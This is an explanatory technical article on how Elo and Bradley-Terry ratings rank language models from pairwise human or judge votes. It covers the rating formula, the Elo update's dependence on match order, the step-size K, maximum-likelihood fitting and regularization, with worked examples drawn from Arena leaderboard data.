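# Elo and Bradley-Terry ratings for language models: what they assume and what they can show

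## How votes between two models become a rating

An Elo or Bradley-Terry rating summarizes how often a competitor beats other competitors. Chess federations have ranked players this way since the 1960s, and researchers and companies have done the same with large language models since 2023. A person reads two models' answers to the same prompt and votes for the better one. A statistical method then turns thousands or millions of votes into one rating per model, and the gap between two ratings predicts how often the higher-rated model will win.

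The main attraction of voting is that it needs no answer key, so people can use it to judge work such as a wedding speech, which no program can mark right or wrong. Marks out of ten don't help much because people grade by different standards. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, asked users only which of two answers they prefer for that reason.

The best-known leaderboard of this kind began in spring 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of the research group LMSYS. It later became a company called LMArena and is now called Arena. The launch post, *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), ranked nine models on about 4,700 votes. On 22 November 2026, Arena's text leaderboard covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026).

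### One battle, from prompt to vote

A battle is one comparison of two models' answers to the same prompt, ending in a vote. The visitor enters a prompt of their choice, and Arena picks two models and shows their answers without names. The visitor then votes for one of the answers. The names appear only after the vote, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026), and the next prompt goes to a new pair. A visitor who can't decide after the first answers can keep chatting with the same two models before voting. The interface that Chiang and colleagues describe also has buttons for "tie" and "both are bad".

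Hiding the models' names keeps voters from favoring a brand. Arena also lets people choose two named models to compare, but according to Arena's *FAQ*, those votes don't count toward the public ranking. Arena filters out battles in which an answer reveals which model wrote it, and votes from users whose voting pattern looks statistically unusual.

Since March 2026, Arena has also converted 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles between two randomly drawn models, and it has counted the resulting votes since 12 May, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). The prompts in these battles are longer and harder on average, and every vote has a winner because Arena discards the battles that users skip.

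The basic example in *Arena-Rank*, the open-source code that computes LMArena's leaderboards, calculates ratings from three columns of data: the first model, the second model and the winner. This plain rating doesn't take into account the prompt, the two answers, the voter's identity or how much better the winner was. More elaborate versions use some of that information.

### Who else uses such ratings

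Several specialised platforms have copied the design with different voters. In *MedArena* (2026), clinicians vote on answers to medical questions. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses votes from compar:IA, France's public arena. On SciArena, researchers put questions about the scientific literature to pairs drawn from 47 models. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports 20,832 votes, including 1,746 ties and 587 marked "both bad".

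The voter can also be another language model, which is far cheaper. Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, call such judges the dominant way to build a leaderboard when human votes cost too much. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) ranks models from the verdicts of judge models. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports an "ELO" for short fiction from 280 judged comparisons between only two models. In *The Token Games* (2026), models set puzzles for one another, and the result of each duel takes the place of a vote.

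Some popular judge benchmarks don't produce a rating. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) describes how Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval compare every model with one fixed opponent, an "anchor", to reduce the number of comparisons. They usually report each model's win rate against that anchor, which can depend heavily on the judge. Kargi and Salinas point out that Gemini 2.5's win rate on Arena-Hard was 79.0% with one judge and 49.1% with another, enough to move it from second place to eighth.

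### The formula, in strengths and in points

The Bradley-Terry model gives each competitor *i* a positive number, its strength $\gamma_i$, and sets the chance that *i* beats *j* at

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i + \gamma_j}.$$

A model with strength 3 beats a model with strength 1 in three battles out of four. The odds of winning, or the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, are the ratio of the two strengths, $\gamma_i / \gamma_j$, here 3 to 1. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so the assumption is that the log-odds of one model beating another equal the difference between the logarithms of their strengths.

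Leaderboards rarely print strengths. They print points on the Elo scale, which comes from chess:

$$R_i = 400 \log_{10} \gamma_i + \text{constant}, \qquad P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_i - R_j)/400}}.$$

By convention, a rating gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 in favor of the higher-rated model, and this sets the odds for every other gap.

| Rating gap | Odds for the higher-rated model | Its predicted win rate |
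|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50.0% |
| 10 | 1.06 to 1 | 51.4% |
| 25 | 1.15 to 1 | 53.6% |
| 50 | 1.33 to 1 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 1.78 to 1 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 3.16 to 1 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |

When two models are almost evenly matched, a gap of about 7 rating points changes the expected win rate by one percentage point. In November 2026, the top two models on Arena's text leaderboard were 7 points apart, with Gemini 4 Carbon at 1,527 and Gemini 4 Argon at 1,520. Under the plain formula, Carbon would win 51.0% of its battles against Argon. The model in fifteenth place, at 1,493, would win about 45% of its battles against Carbon, and Granite 4.1 8B, a small and very cheap model at 1,305, would win about 22%. Having many places between two models on a leaderboard can therefore make them look much further apart than voters find them.

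"Win rate" here includes ties. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), an analysis of 1.8 million Arena battles, follows a common practice and counts both a tie and a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each side. A predicted win rate of 51% is therefore an average score, and the share of outright wins can be lower. This scoring also doesn't distinguish a tie between two excellent answers from a tie between two useless ones.

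The conversion from strengths to ratings depends on the base of the logarithm. Statistical software usually returns strengths in natural logarithms, and Kargi and Salinas correctly multiply theirs by 400/ln 10, about 173.7. A technical post by Arena describes multiplying the coefficients by 400 and adding 1,000. Someone who followed that literally, using the natural-logarithm formula in the same post, would get a scale on which 400 points mean odds of only 2.7 to 1. A model that wins 60% of its battles would lead by 162 points on that scale, compared with 70 on the standard one. The post calls the conversion "purely cosmetic", which is fair for the fitted predictions, but the multiplier matters to anyone who looks up the gap in a table like the one above.

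The choice of voter also affects the size of the gaps between ratings, even when it barely changes the order of the models. Kargi and Salinas had eight judge models decide battles among 55 models from Arena data and compared the resulting ratings with those from human votes. Each judge's ranking was close to the human one, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. The ratings differed from the human ones by 28 to 63 points on average, depending on the judge. An error of 63 points can make it look as if one of two evenly matched models would win 59% of the time.

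### Why only differences count

Add 500 points to every model on a leaderboard. Each prediction uses only $R_i - R_j$, and

$$(R_i + 500) - (R_j + 500) = R_i - R_j,$$

so no predicted win rate changes. In terms of strengths, the same move multiplies every $\gamma$ by one common factor, which cancels out of the fraction. The votes therefore cannot settle the overall level of the ratings, and whoever computes them has to pick one.

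Papers anchor their rating scales differently. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* sets GPT-4-0613, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 from June 2023, at 1,000. *What Wins a Vote?* sets the average of all models to 1,000. Kargi and Salinas build their scale around 1,500, and *The Token Games* uses the model that comes first alphabetically as its fixed point. GPT-4-0613 had 1,153 points on the leaderboard in LMSYS's December 2023 *Chatbot Arena* update, but its lower rating of 1,000 in the first paper doesn't mean it got worse, because the two scales have different anchors.

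People can go wrong when they compare ratings from separate lists. The sample output of *Arena-Rank* has Gemini 2.5 Pro on top with 1,124 points, while the leader in November 2026 had 1,527. The 403-point gap and the 10-to-1 odds it appears to imply are meaningless, because nothing ties the two scales to a common level. *Polyrating* (2024) describes the same problem with leaderboards for separate tasks, where adding 40 points to every model's coding rating would fit the votes just as well. A higher rating for coding than for writing therefore doesn't show that a model is better at coding.

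A rating measures how a model compares with the other models, not its absolute quality. If every model improved but all the head-to-head win rates stayed the same, the gaps between their ratings would not change.

### A prediction for two models that never met

The formula also applies to pairs of models that have never faced each other. Suppose A beats B in 60% of their battles, B beats C in 60% of theirs, and A has never faced C.

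A win rate of 60% means odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1. Give C a strength of 1. Then B must have 1.5 to produce the right odds against C, and A must have 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to produce the right odds against B. That leaves no freedom for the third pair:

$$P(A \text{ beats } C) = \frac{2.25}{2.25 + 1} = 69.2\%.$$

Each 60% win rate in the chain corresponds to a gap of 70.4 Elo points, so A is rated 140.9 points above C. The gaps add because the odds multiply. If C also had a 60% chance of beating a fourth model, A's predicted chance of beating that model would be 77.1%.

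Large leaderboards could hardly work without indirect comparisons. With 427 models there are 90,951 possible pairs, and many of those pairs cannot have met. LLaMA 13B ranked eighth of nine on the first leaderboard in May 2023 and was still listed in November 2026, at place 426. Arena takes old models out of battles, so LLaMA 13B has almost certainly never faced Gemini 4 Carbon. Chains of intermediate opponents put both on one scale.

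The 69.2% depends on the formula, because two win rates of 60% do not logically imply anything about A and C. If the two did meet and A won only 55%, no three strengths could reproduce all three results, which statisticians call misspecification. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that *n* competitors have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 separate win rates, and that the Bradley-Terry model describes them all with *n* − 1 free numbers. For Arena's text leaderboard, that means describing 90,951 win rates with 426 numbers. Whether this simplification does much harm depends on the votes, and one can check it only for pairs that have met.

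### Zermelo, Bradley and Terry, and the two meanings of "Elo"

The German mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the formula in 1929 (some accounts say 1928) for tournaments in which everyone plays everyone. He called the strengths *Spielstärken*, "playing strengths". The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered the formula in 1952 without knowing his work, as *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) recounts, and the model is named after them. Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master in the United States, devised the chess ratings named after him.

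*Modelling Competitive Sports* (2017) separates Elo's system into two parts. The first is a formula for the odds, mathematically very close to Bradley and Terry's. The second is a quick rule for revising two players' ratings after each game. With language models, "Elo" can refer to either part. The Elo scale is only a set of units, the points in the table above. The Elo update computes ratings by processing the battles one at a time, and it moves both ratings further when the result is more surprising.

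Arena started with the Elo update and in December 2023 switched to a Bradley-Terry fit, which uses all the votes at once. The ratings stayed on the Elo scale, so many people kept calling them Elo ratings. SciArena and *Rubric Curriculum RL* also publish "Elo" ratings from a Bradley-Terry fit, while *MedArena* reports ratings from both methods. The label on a leaderboard is therefore a poor guide to how the ratings were computed, and the methods description is more useful. A K-factor, the constant that sets how far one result moves a rating, points to the Elo update, while "maximum likelihood" or "logistic regression" over all the votes points to a Bradley-Terry fit.

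### The assumptions behind the number

The formula converts strengths into win rates. Estimating strengths from real votes, and then concluding which model people prefer, requires six further assumptions. A published Bradley-Terry rating normally relies on all six, while the Elo update relaxes the first by letting ratings drift over time.

- Each model's strength stays fixed for as long as the votes come in, even though a company can change the system behind an unchanged name.
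- The order of the votes carries no information, so that shuffling them would lose nothing.
- The votes are independent of one another, although a single visitor may cast dozens of them.
- The choice of opponents is harmless, so that a model's rating does not depend on whom it happened to face.
- One score per model is enough to reproduce its win rates against every opponent, which rules out patterns like rock-paper-scissors.
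- All the votes come from one population of prompts and voters, and that population resembles the people and tasks for which somebody wants to use the rating.

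## How the Elo update depends on the order of matches

The Elo update processes battles one at a time and never returns to an old one. This suits chess, where results arrive over decades and players get better or worse. But it also means that the same votes in a different order give different ratings, which is awkward for language models with fixed weights.

### The rule, worked through by hand

Before a battle between A and B, their current ratings imply an expected score for A, $E_A$, which is the predicted win rate from the formula in the previous section. After the vote, both ratings move:

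$$R_A \leftarrow R_A + K(S_A - E_A), \qquad R_B \leftarrow R_B - K(S_A - E_A).$$

Here $S_A$ is A's actual score, which is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Zhao and colleagues count a tie as 0.5. The K-factor, $K$, is the maximum number of points a rating can change in one battle. B loses whatever A gains, so the total never changes. If A leads by 400 points and K is 32, A gains 2.9 points for a win and loses 29.1 for a defeat.

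Now let A and B both start at 1,000, again with K = 32. A wins the first battle. Its expected score was 0.5, so it gains 16 points, and the ratings become 1,016 and 984. B wins the second. A's 32-point lead raised its expected score to 0.546, so it loses 32 × 0.546 = 17.5 points. A ends at 998.5 and B at 1,001.5. Each model has won once, but A is 3 points behind. If B had won first, A would be 3 points ahead.

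Longer streaks make this much worse. Suppose A wins ten battles in a row against B and then loses ten. The first win widens the gap by 32 points and the tenth by only 15, because by then the ratings already predict that A will win. After the tenth win, A leads by 221 points. The first loss cuts that lead by 50, the sixth puts A behind, and after the tenth A trails by 130 points, which predicts that A will win 32% of its battles against B. If the ten losses come first, A finishes 130 points ahead and the prediction is 68%, even though A has won half its battles in both cases.

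Order matters because each update starts from the current ratings and reduces the effect of earlier results, so later results count more. When two models are rated about equally, a new battle first shrinks the gap between them by a fixed share, roughly $K \ln 10 / 800$, and then adds or subtracts K points. For K = 32, the share is 9%. In the two-battle example, A's 32-point lead shrinks to 29, and B's win then takes off 32, leaving A 3 points behind.

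K therefore controls both how far one vote moves a rating and how quickly old votes stop mattering. The table shows both effects for two equally good models that play only each other. The last column gives the standard deviation of the rating gap after a very long run, which measures how far apart the ratings typically stray when the true gap is zero.

| K | Battles until a result counts half | A's lead after ten wins, then ten losses | Typical stray gap in the long run |
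|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | −0.3 | 13 |
| 4 | 60 | −4 | 26 |
| 16 | 15 | −48 | 54 |
| 32 | 7 | −130 | 78 |

In a large pool, where a model meets many opponents whose ratings stay roughly constant, the influence of an old result takes about twice as many battles to fade. Even so, at K = 32 the rating of a model with thousands of votes depends mostly on the last few dozen.

Chess organisations deliberately give recent games more weight. They commonly set K, the factor that scales each rating update, to 32 for novices, who improve fast, and 16 for experienced players. A language model with frozen weights doesn't improve between votes, so there is no reason to count later votes more.

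### Where the rule comes from

The update looks like a rule of thumb, but it follows from the Bradley-Terry model with a little calculus. Write $\theta_i = \ln \gamma_i$ for the logarithm of a model's strength, so that A's predicted chance of winning is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B)}}.$$

One can grade that prediction with a loss, a penalty that is small when the actual result had a high predicted probability:

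$$\ell = -\big[S_A \ln p + (1 - S_A)\ln(1 - p)\big].$$

A prediction of 50% has a log loss of $\ln 2 = 0.693$ whatever the outcome. A confident prediction has a smaller loss when it is right and a much larger one when it is wrong.

How does the loss change if $\theta_A$ goes up slightly? The prediction $p$ rises at the rate $p(1-p)$, and multiplying through gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta_A} = -\left(\frac{S_A}{p} - \frac{1 - S_A}{1 - p}\right)p(1 - p) = -(S_A - p).$$

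For $\theta_B$ the sign flips. Gradient descent is the standard method for reducing a loss: move each number a small step in the direction that lowers it. With a step size $\eta$, that means

$$\theta_A \leftarrow \theta_A + \eta(S_A - p), \qquad \theta_B \leftarrow \theta_B - \eta(S_A - p).$$

In rating points, this is the Elo update with $K = 173.7\,\eta$, so a K-factor of 32 is a step size of 0.18. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) puts the customary range of step sizes at 0.06 to 0.23, or K between 10 and 40. This interpretation of the Elo update predates the leaderboards. *Modelling Competitive Sports* (2017) pointed out that K is a learning rate, which people usually set by hand but could tune on data. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) recovered Elo's original updates with learning rates of 16 and 32.

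Online gradient descent takes one step per battle, using only that battle's loss. A single vote is a poor guide to where the ratings should end up. If A has just won, raising A's rating lowers the loss for that vote, however high the rating already is. Only votes against A push its rating back down, and those are processed in separate steps, so the ratings keep moving. In *am-ELO*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) say the method's central weakness is that gradient descent on individual votes rarely converges.

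### What the regret bound guarantees

Results about online gradient descent carry over to Elo, and the best known of them concerns regret. Let the ratings predict each battle before it happens and add up the losses. Then look back over all $T$ battles, find the single fixed set of ratings that would have predicted them best, and add up its losses too. Regret is the difference:

$$\text{Regret}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(\theta_t) - \min_{\theta} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(\theta).$$

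The loss is convex, so every local minimum is also a global minimum. A standard theorem for convex losses bounds regret by a constant times $\sqrt{T}$ when the step size shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$, so regret per battle falls toward zero. Tang and colleagues apply this theorem to Elo with $N$ competitors and get an average regret of at most a constant times $\sqrt{N/T}$.

The theorem holds for any order of battles, even if the competitors change or the Bradley-Terry formula is wrong. On average, Elo's predictions will be nearly as good as those of the best fixed ratings chosen in hindsight. If those predictions are bad, Elo's may be equally bad.

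Tang and colleagues ran Elo on 1,493,621 Chatbot Arena battles among 129 models. With their constants (ratings within 5 of zero on the natural-log scale, gradient norms of at most $\sqrt{2}$), the bound on average regret is 0.197. Elo's average loss on those battles was 0.661, which is 0.032 better than predicting 50% every time (0.693). The bound allows an error about six times as large as that advantage, and it would take roughly 55 million battles to bring the bound down to 0.032. The theorem alone therefore doesn't explain why Elo did well on this data.

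Regret also doesn't directly measure the final ratings, which are what a leaderboard shows. In the earlier example, model A wins all its battles first and then loses all the rest. If each streak lasts a million battles and the step size shrinks like $1/\sqrt{t}$, Elo predicts both streaks well apart from a stretch of large errors after the switch, so its regret is very low. But it ends with A rated far behind, even though A won half its battles.

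Shrinking the step size over time removes the dependence on order when the votes arrive in random order from a source that stays the same. As the step shrinks, the rating averages over more votes and each new one matters less. Tang and colleagues argue that with unlimited data the ratings then approach those from fitting all the votes at once. Two different shuffles of a long enough record would therefore give nearly the same ratings.

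Their results for Elo, incidentally, come from a shrinking step. Someone who runs the update with K fixed at 32 can't borrow the bound.

### Why a fixed K never settles

With a fixed K, the thousandth vote can move the rating as much as the first. Cortez and Tossounian (2024), in *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems*, studied an ideal case in which true strengths never change, opponents are drawn at random and the Elo formula gives the exact win probabilities. The influence of the starting ratings fades exponentially fast, but the ratings keep fluctuating within a stable distribution instead of converging to the true strengths or any other fixed values. For small K, the average distance from the true strengths shrinks at least as fast as the square root of K, and simulations suggest no faster. Halving the error therefore takes a K four times smaller, which also makes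 the influence of the starting ratings fade about four times more slowly. The last column of the table above follows the same square-root pattern.

A fixed K does guarantee something weaker, and it takes one line to see why. Add up all the updates to A's rating over $n$ battles and divide by $Kn$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum (S_A - E_A) = \frac{R_A^{\text{end}} - R_A^{\text{start}}}{Kn}.$$

The left side is the difference between A's actual win rate and the average win rate that Elo predicted for it. If the rating stays within bounds, the right side goes to zero as battles accumulate, whatever the order of results. For a rating that has moved 200 points over 1,000 battles at K = 32, the difference is 0.6 percentage points. In the example of ten wins and ten losses, 20 battles were too few to make the difference small, and the predictions averaged 60% when the actual win rate was 50%.

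Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani (2025), in *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning*, develop this into a general theory and show that it neither implies low regret nor follows from it. They also tried several step sizes on Chatbot Arena votes. The largest step brought the average error to zero fastest but had the worst loss, and the next largest was a much better compromise. Steps that shrank over time gave much smoother ratings but took longer to remove the average error. So predictions can be right on average over a long run while the ratings on any given day, including the day a leaderboard records them, are well off.

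One remedy is to average the ratings over time, starting once the early battles have little effect. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti (2024), in *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains*, prove that such averages come close to the true strengths for a version of Elo that caps the ratings. Averaging evens out the random fluctuations but leaves a bias, because with a fixed step size K even the long-run mean is slightly wrong. Their bound on the squared bias grows in proportion to K, so K must still be small.

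### The 2023 experiments

*Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of how much the order of matches affects Elo ratings for language models. They simulated 1,000 battles between two models, with a true win rate of 0.51, 0.55 or 0.6 for the better one. Then they reshuffled the same results, reset both ratings to 1,400 and ran the update again. They compared the ratings from a single order with the average over 100 reorderings, for K-factors of 1, 8, 16, 32 and 64.

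At a win rate of 0.6 or more, the ratings reliably ranked the models correctly. Near 0.5, a single run often ranked the worse model higher, and a higher K made this more common. Averaging over 100 reorderings of the matches made the ratings more stable, and using more than 100 helped little.

A second simulation used three models. A played B, and B played C, but A never played C. A "far better" model was set to win 75% of its battles, and the better model in a close pair was set to win 51% (54% in one case). The study reports four such contests, each under four settings. Its ratings put the models in the wrong order in 6 of the 16 runs, but the published table marks only two of those runs with warning stars.

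| Contest | K | Orders averaged | Ratings of A, B, C | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A far better than B, B close to C | 1 | 1 | 1502, 1337, 1360 | C above B |
| A far better than B, B close to C | 1 | 100 | 1496, 1343, 1361 | C above B |
| A close to B, B far better than C | 1 | 1 | 1438, 1455, 1307 | B above A |
| A close to B, B far better than C | 1 | 100 | 1434, 1454, 1312 | B above A |
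| A close to B, B far better than C | 16 | 1 | 1440, 1481, 1279 | B above A |
| All three close | 16 | 1 | 1407, 1386, 1406 | C above B |

The simulated win rates were perfectly transitive (if A beats B and B beats C, A should beat C), so the errors must come from the computation or from chance. These results therefore don't support Boubdir and colleagues' interpretation that Elo's assumption of transitivity is fragile.

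Three separate causes are at work, and only one of them is the order of the battles.

The four errors at K = 1 occur because the step is too small. A 75% win rate corresponds to a gap of 191 points. In the first contest, the gap between A and B, averaged over 100 reorderings, was only 153 points at K = 1, compared with 185 at K = 16. B's rating drops quickly because B keeps losing to A. C's rating can drop only when C plays B, so it lags and is still too high when the battles end. In the next contest, B's rating rises as B beats C, while A's lags. Every reordering has the same lag, so averaging over 100 of them reduces the noise but does not remove the error.

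The order of matches caused both errors at K = 16. In the contest where A and B are close, a single run put B 41 points ahead, but the average over 100 reorderings put A ahead by 7, which is what a 51% win rate implies.

Sampling noise is the third cause. If a model's true win rate is 51%, it will win fewer than half of 1,000 battles about a quarter of the time. In those cases, no method of processing the votes can show that it is the better model. Noise also distorts the estimated gaps between models. In the contest with three close models, the averaged K = 16 run puts B 18 points above C, but the true gap is 7. That 11-point error is about one standard error for 1,000 battles.

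The study also used human votes on 400 prompts, excluding ties. Flan-T5-XXL beat the smaller Flan-T5-XL in 64% of battles and Dolly-v2-12B in 79%, and these lopsided pairs kept their order under every setting. Dolly-v2-7B beat Dolly-v2-12B by 51% to 49%. The order of that pair changed between single runs but became stable with 100 reorderings and a fairly small K. Even with a stable order, a 51% win rate over 400 votes doesn't show that the 7B model is better, because the standard error is 2.5 percentage points. It would take about 10,000 votes for 51% to be two standard errors above 50%.

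### What averaging over reorderings repairs

In 2023, Arena was already averaging its ratings over 1,000 random orderings of the votes. LMSYS had found that the ratings varied considerably under the ordinary update, and had first tried to choose a K that would keep them stable while letting new models climb quickly.

The average rating over all possible orders of the votes doesn't depend on the order in which they arrived, and the average over a large random sample of orders comes close to it. The number of reorderings needed depends on K. With K = 32, the gap between two equal models typically varies by 78 points from one order to another, so an average over 100 reorderings still varies by about 8 points, which is more than the gap between the top two models on Arena's leaderboard in November 2026. The variation falls to 2.5 points with 1,000 reorderings and to 1.2 with 4,000.

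Recent projects still average Elo ratings over many match orders. *Auto-Research Arena* (2026), a benchmark for automated AI research, uses K = 32, starts every competitor at 1,500 and averages over 4,000 permutations. *(Towards) Scalable Reliable Automated Evaluation with Large Language Models* (2026) follows the advice of Boubdir and colleagues and describes the result as a "definitive ordered list". That description is too strong, because reshuffling adds no votes, and if A beat B by luck, that win is counted in every permutation.

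The averaged ratings still depend on K. Suppose A wins 15 of 20 battles against B. A gap of 191 points reproduces this 75% win rate. Averaged over all orders, the update gives A a lead of only about 36 points with K = 4 and roughly 155 with K = 32. The models start with equal ratings, and 20 small updates don't move them far apart. Win rates calculated from these ratings therefore vary with K. Averaging over more permutations makes the result for each K more precise but doesn't remove this dependence.

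This problem mostly goes away with plenty of votes. LMSYS found that its averaged Elo ratings were very similar to those from a Bradley-Terry fit, with almost the same ranking. Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on 4,321 early Arena votes among 20 models, averaging Elo over 1,000 shuffles, and found nearly identical mean squared prediction errors of 0.1238 for Elo and 0.1234 for the fit. Even so, the methods disagreed on two closely rated models, the kind people consult a leaderboard to compare: averaged Elo placed Koala-13B above Vicuna-7B, while the fit placed it below.

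Shuffling also discards any information in the order of matches. Tang and colleagues ran Elo on 11.6 million online chess games from 2014, once in the real order and 100 times in random orders. The ratings from the real order were an outlier (p = 0.01), as expected if players improve or the pairings change during the year. An average over shuffles would blend a player's January form with their December form. It would also blend the versions of a language model whose provider changed it midway, so such changes need to be checked for separately.

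If the models are fixed, though, there is little reason to simulate thousands of orders. All the votes are already recorded, so one can minimize their summed loss directly, as Arena has done since December 2023. This method needs no K-factor, and its result doesn't depend on the order of the votes.

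## Fitting all votes at once with the Bradley-Terry model

A Bradley-Terry fit finds the ratings under which the whole record of votes is most probable, a method statisticians call maximum likelihood.

### The likelihood is a logistic regression

We ignore ties for now. Let $w_{ij}$ be the number of times model *i* beat model *j*, and let $n_{ij} = w_{ij} + w_{ji}$ be the number of battles between them. As before, $\theta_i$ is the logarithm of model *i*'s strength, and *i* beats *j* with probability $p_{ij} = 1/(1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)})$.

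If the votes are independent, the probability of the whole record is the product of the probabilities of the single votes. This product is the likelihood, and its logarithm is a sum:

$$\ln L(\theta) = \sum_{i \neq j} w_{ij} \ln p_{ij}.$$

This is the total log loss from the previous section with the sign flipped, so the most probable ratings also have the lowest total loss.

The calculation is an ordinary logistic regression, so any statistics package can do it. Each battle becomes a row with one column per model. The row has +1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for all others, and the outcome is 1 if the left model won. With columns for A, B and C, a battle between A on the left and C on the right gives the row (+1, 0, −1). Multiplying this row by the strengths gives $\theta_A - \theta_C$, the log-odds that A wins. Arena puts the −1 on the first model and predicts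 wins for the second, which gives the same ratings.

The regression should have no intercept, the constant that regression software usually adds by default. An intercept would give a bonus to the answer on the left, but the plain Bradley-Terry model assumes that position has no effect.

The loss is convex, so two people who fit the same votes with different software should get the same ratings if they anchor the scale at the same point.

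### Actual wins equal expected wins

At the peak, a small change in any $\theta_i$ leaves the log-likelihood unchanged, so its slope is zero. The battles between *i* and *j* contribute

$$w_{ij}(1 - p_{ij}) - w_{ji}\,p_{ij} = w_{ij} - n_{ij}\,p_{ij}$$

to the slope. Adding up over all opponents and setting the result to zero gives

$$\sum_j w_{ij} = \sum_j n_{ij}\,p_{ij}.$$

The left side is the number of battles that model *i* won. The right side is its expected number of wins under the ratings, given how often it met each opponent. The fit makes the two exactly equal for every model on the votes at hand, whereas the Elo update makes them only approximately equal over a long run.

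Individual results don't appear in this condition, only each model's total. Collecting terms shows that the same is true of the log-likelihood itself. With $W_i$ for the total wins of model *i*,

$$\ln L(\theta) = \sum_i W_i\,\theta_i - \sum_{i<j} n_{ij} \ln\left(e^{\theta_i} + e^{\theta_j}\right).$$

If the number of battles between each pair of models is fixed, the ratings depend only on each model's total wins, not on when it won or which opponents it beat.

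The table shows three different sets of results for three models, with each pair compared 100 times. Each model's win total is the same in all three sets. The table also shows the results that the fitted ratings predict.

| | Record 1 | Record 2 | Record 3 | Predicted by the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's wins against B | 55 | 60 | 80 | 55.0 |
| B's wins against C | 55 | 60 | 80 | 55.0 |
| A's wins against C | 60 | 55 | 35 | 60.0 |
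| Total wins of A, B, C | 115, 100, 85 | 115, 100, 85 | 115, 100, 85 | 115, 100, 85 |

All three records give A 1,035 points, B 1,000 and C 965. These ratings describe record 1 almost perfectly. In record 3, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so there is no sensible order. Yet the ratings are exactly the same, and so is the average loss of 0.683 per vote. Someone who sees only the ratings, or only the loss, can't tell a consistent ranking from a cycle. Comparing predictions with results for each pair would reveal the difference.

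One can find these ratings by hand. In terms of strengths, the condition rearranges to

$$\gamma_i \leftarrow \frac{W_i}{\sum_j n_{ij}/(\gamma_i + \gamma_j)}.$$

All strengths start at 1. The right side is then 115/(50 + 50) = 1.15 for A, 1.00 for B and 0.85 for C, which puts A 24 points ahead of B. Repeating the calculation with the new strengths widens the lead to 31 points, then to 34, and it settles at 35.

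The rule about totals means that a model gets no extra credit for beating a strong opponent, contrary to a common intuition. Suppose a model plays the best and the worst model on a leaderboard once each and wins one of the two battles. Its rating is the same whichever battle it won, because a surprising win over the best model comes with an equally surprising loss to the worst. A difficult schedule does help, because the model needs fewer wins for a given rating.

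If every pair of models meets equally often, the ranking is the order of the win totals, and the fit adds only the distances between models. On an uneven schedule like Arena's, the fit also corrects for the strength of the opponents, so the order can differ from a ranking by win rate.

Fang and colleagues give a further reason for choosing this formula. Of the many tables of win rates that would reproduce a given set of average scores, the Bradley-Terry table has the highest entropy, meaning it stays as close to even odds as the scores allow. In that sense, the formula assumes as little as possible beyond the scores. This does not show that the true win rates follow it.

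### When the votes don't determine a rating

Suppose A beats B in all ten of their battles. The probability of that record is 39% if A's rating is 400 points higher, 91% if it is 800 points higher, and 99% if it is 1,200 points higher. A larger gap always makes the record more probable, so the likelihood has no maximum and A's fitted rating increases without limit. The condition on win totals gives the same result, since A can have ten expected wins in ten battles only if its chance of winning is exactly 1.

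A group of models can cause the same problem even if each of them has lost some battles. If two new models trade wins with each other but never lose to an older model, the gap between the pair and the rest is infinite. According to Fang and colleagues, the mathematician Lester Ford Jr. proved in 1957 that finite ratings exist, and are unique up to a common shift, if and only if every way of splitting the models into two groups leaves each group with at least one win against the other.

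If no model in one group is ever compared with a model in another, the gap between the two groups' ratings is undetermined rather than infinite, because every value fits the votes equally well.

An unbeaten newcomer is unlikely on Arena's text leaderboard because each model gets so many votes, but it is more likely on a small leaderboard. A model with a 99% chance of beating each opponent has a 37% chance of finishing 100 battles without a loss. The optimizer may not report a problem when this happens, because it stops after a set number of steps or once the improvements become tiny. It then returns a large rating that depends more on the stopping rule than on the votes.

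The usual remedy is regularization, which adds a penalty for extreme ratings. With a ridge penalty, one maximizes

$$\ln L(\theta) - \lambda \sum_i \theta_i^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strong the penalty is. The peak is now always finite and unique. The penalty even fixes the level of the scale, because the total is smallest when the $\theta$ values average zero. Arena includes a term of this kind in its general formula, to prevent overfitting and to guarantee a single solution when votes are few.

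Regularization replaces the infinite rating with one that depends on $\lambda$. The next table gives A's lead over B, in Elo points, for a leaderboard of only these two models.

| Record of A against B | No penalty | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 wins in 10 battles | infinite | 911 | 584 | 284 |
| 100 wins in 100 battles | infinite | 1,256 | 911 | 584 |
| 60 wins in 100 battles | 70 | 70 | 70 | 68 |

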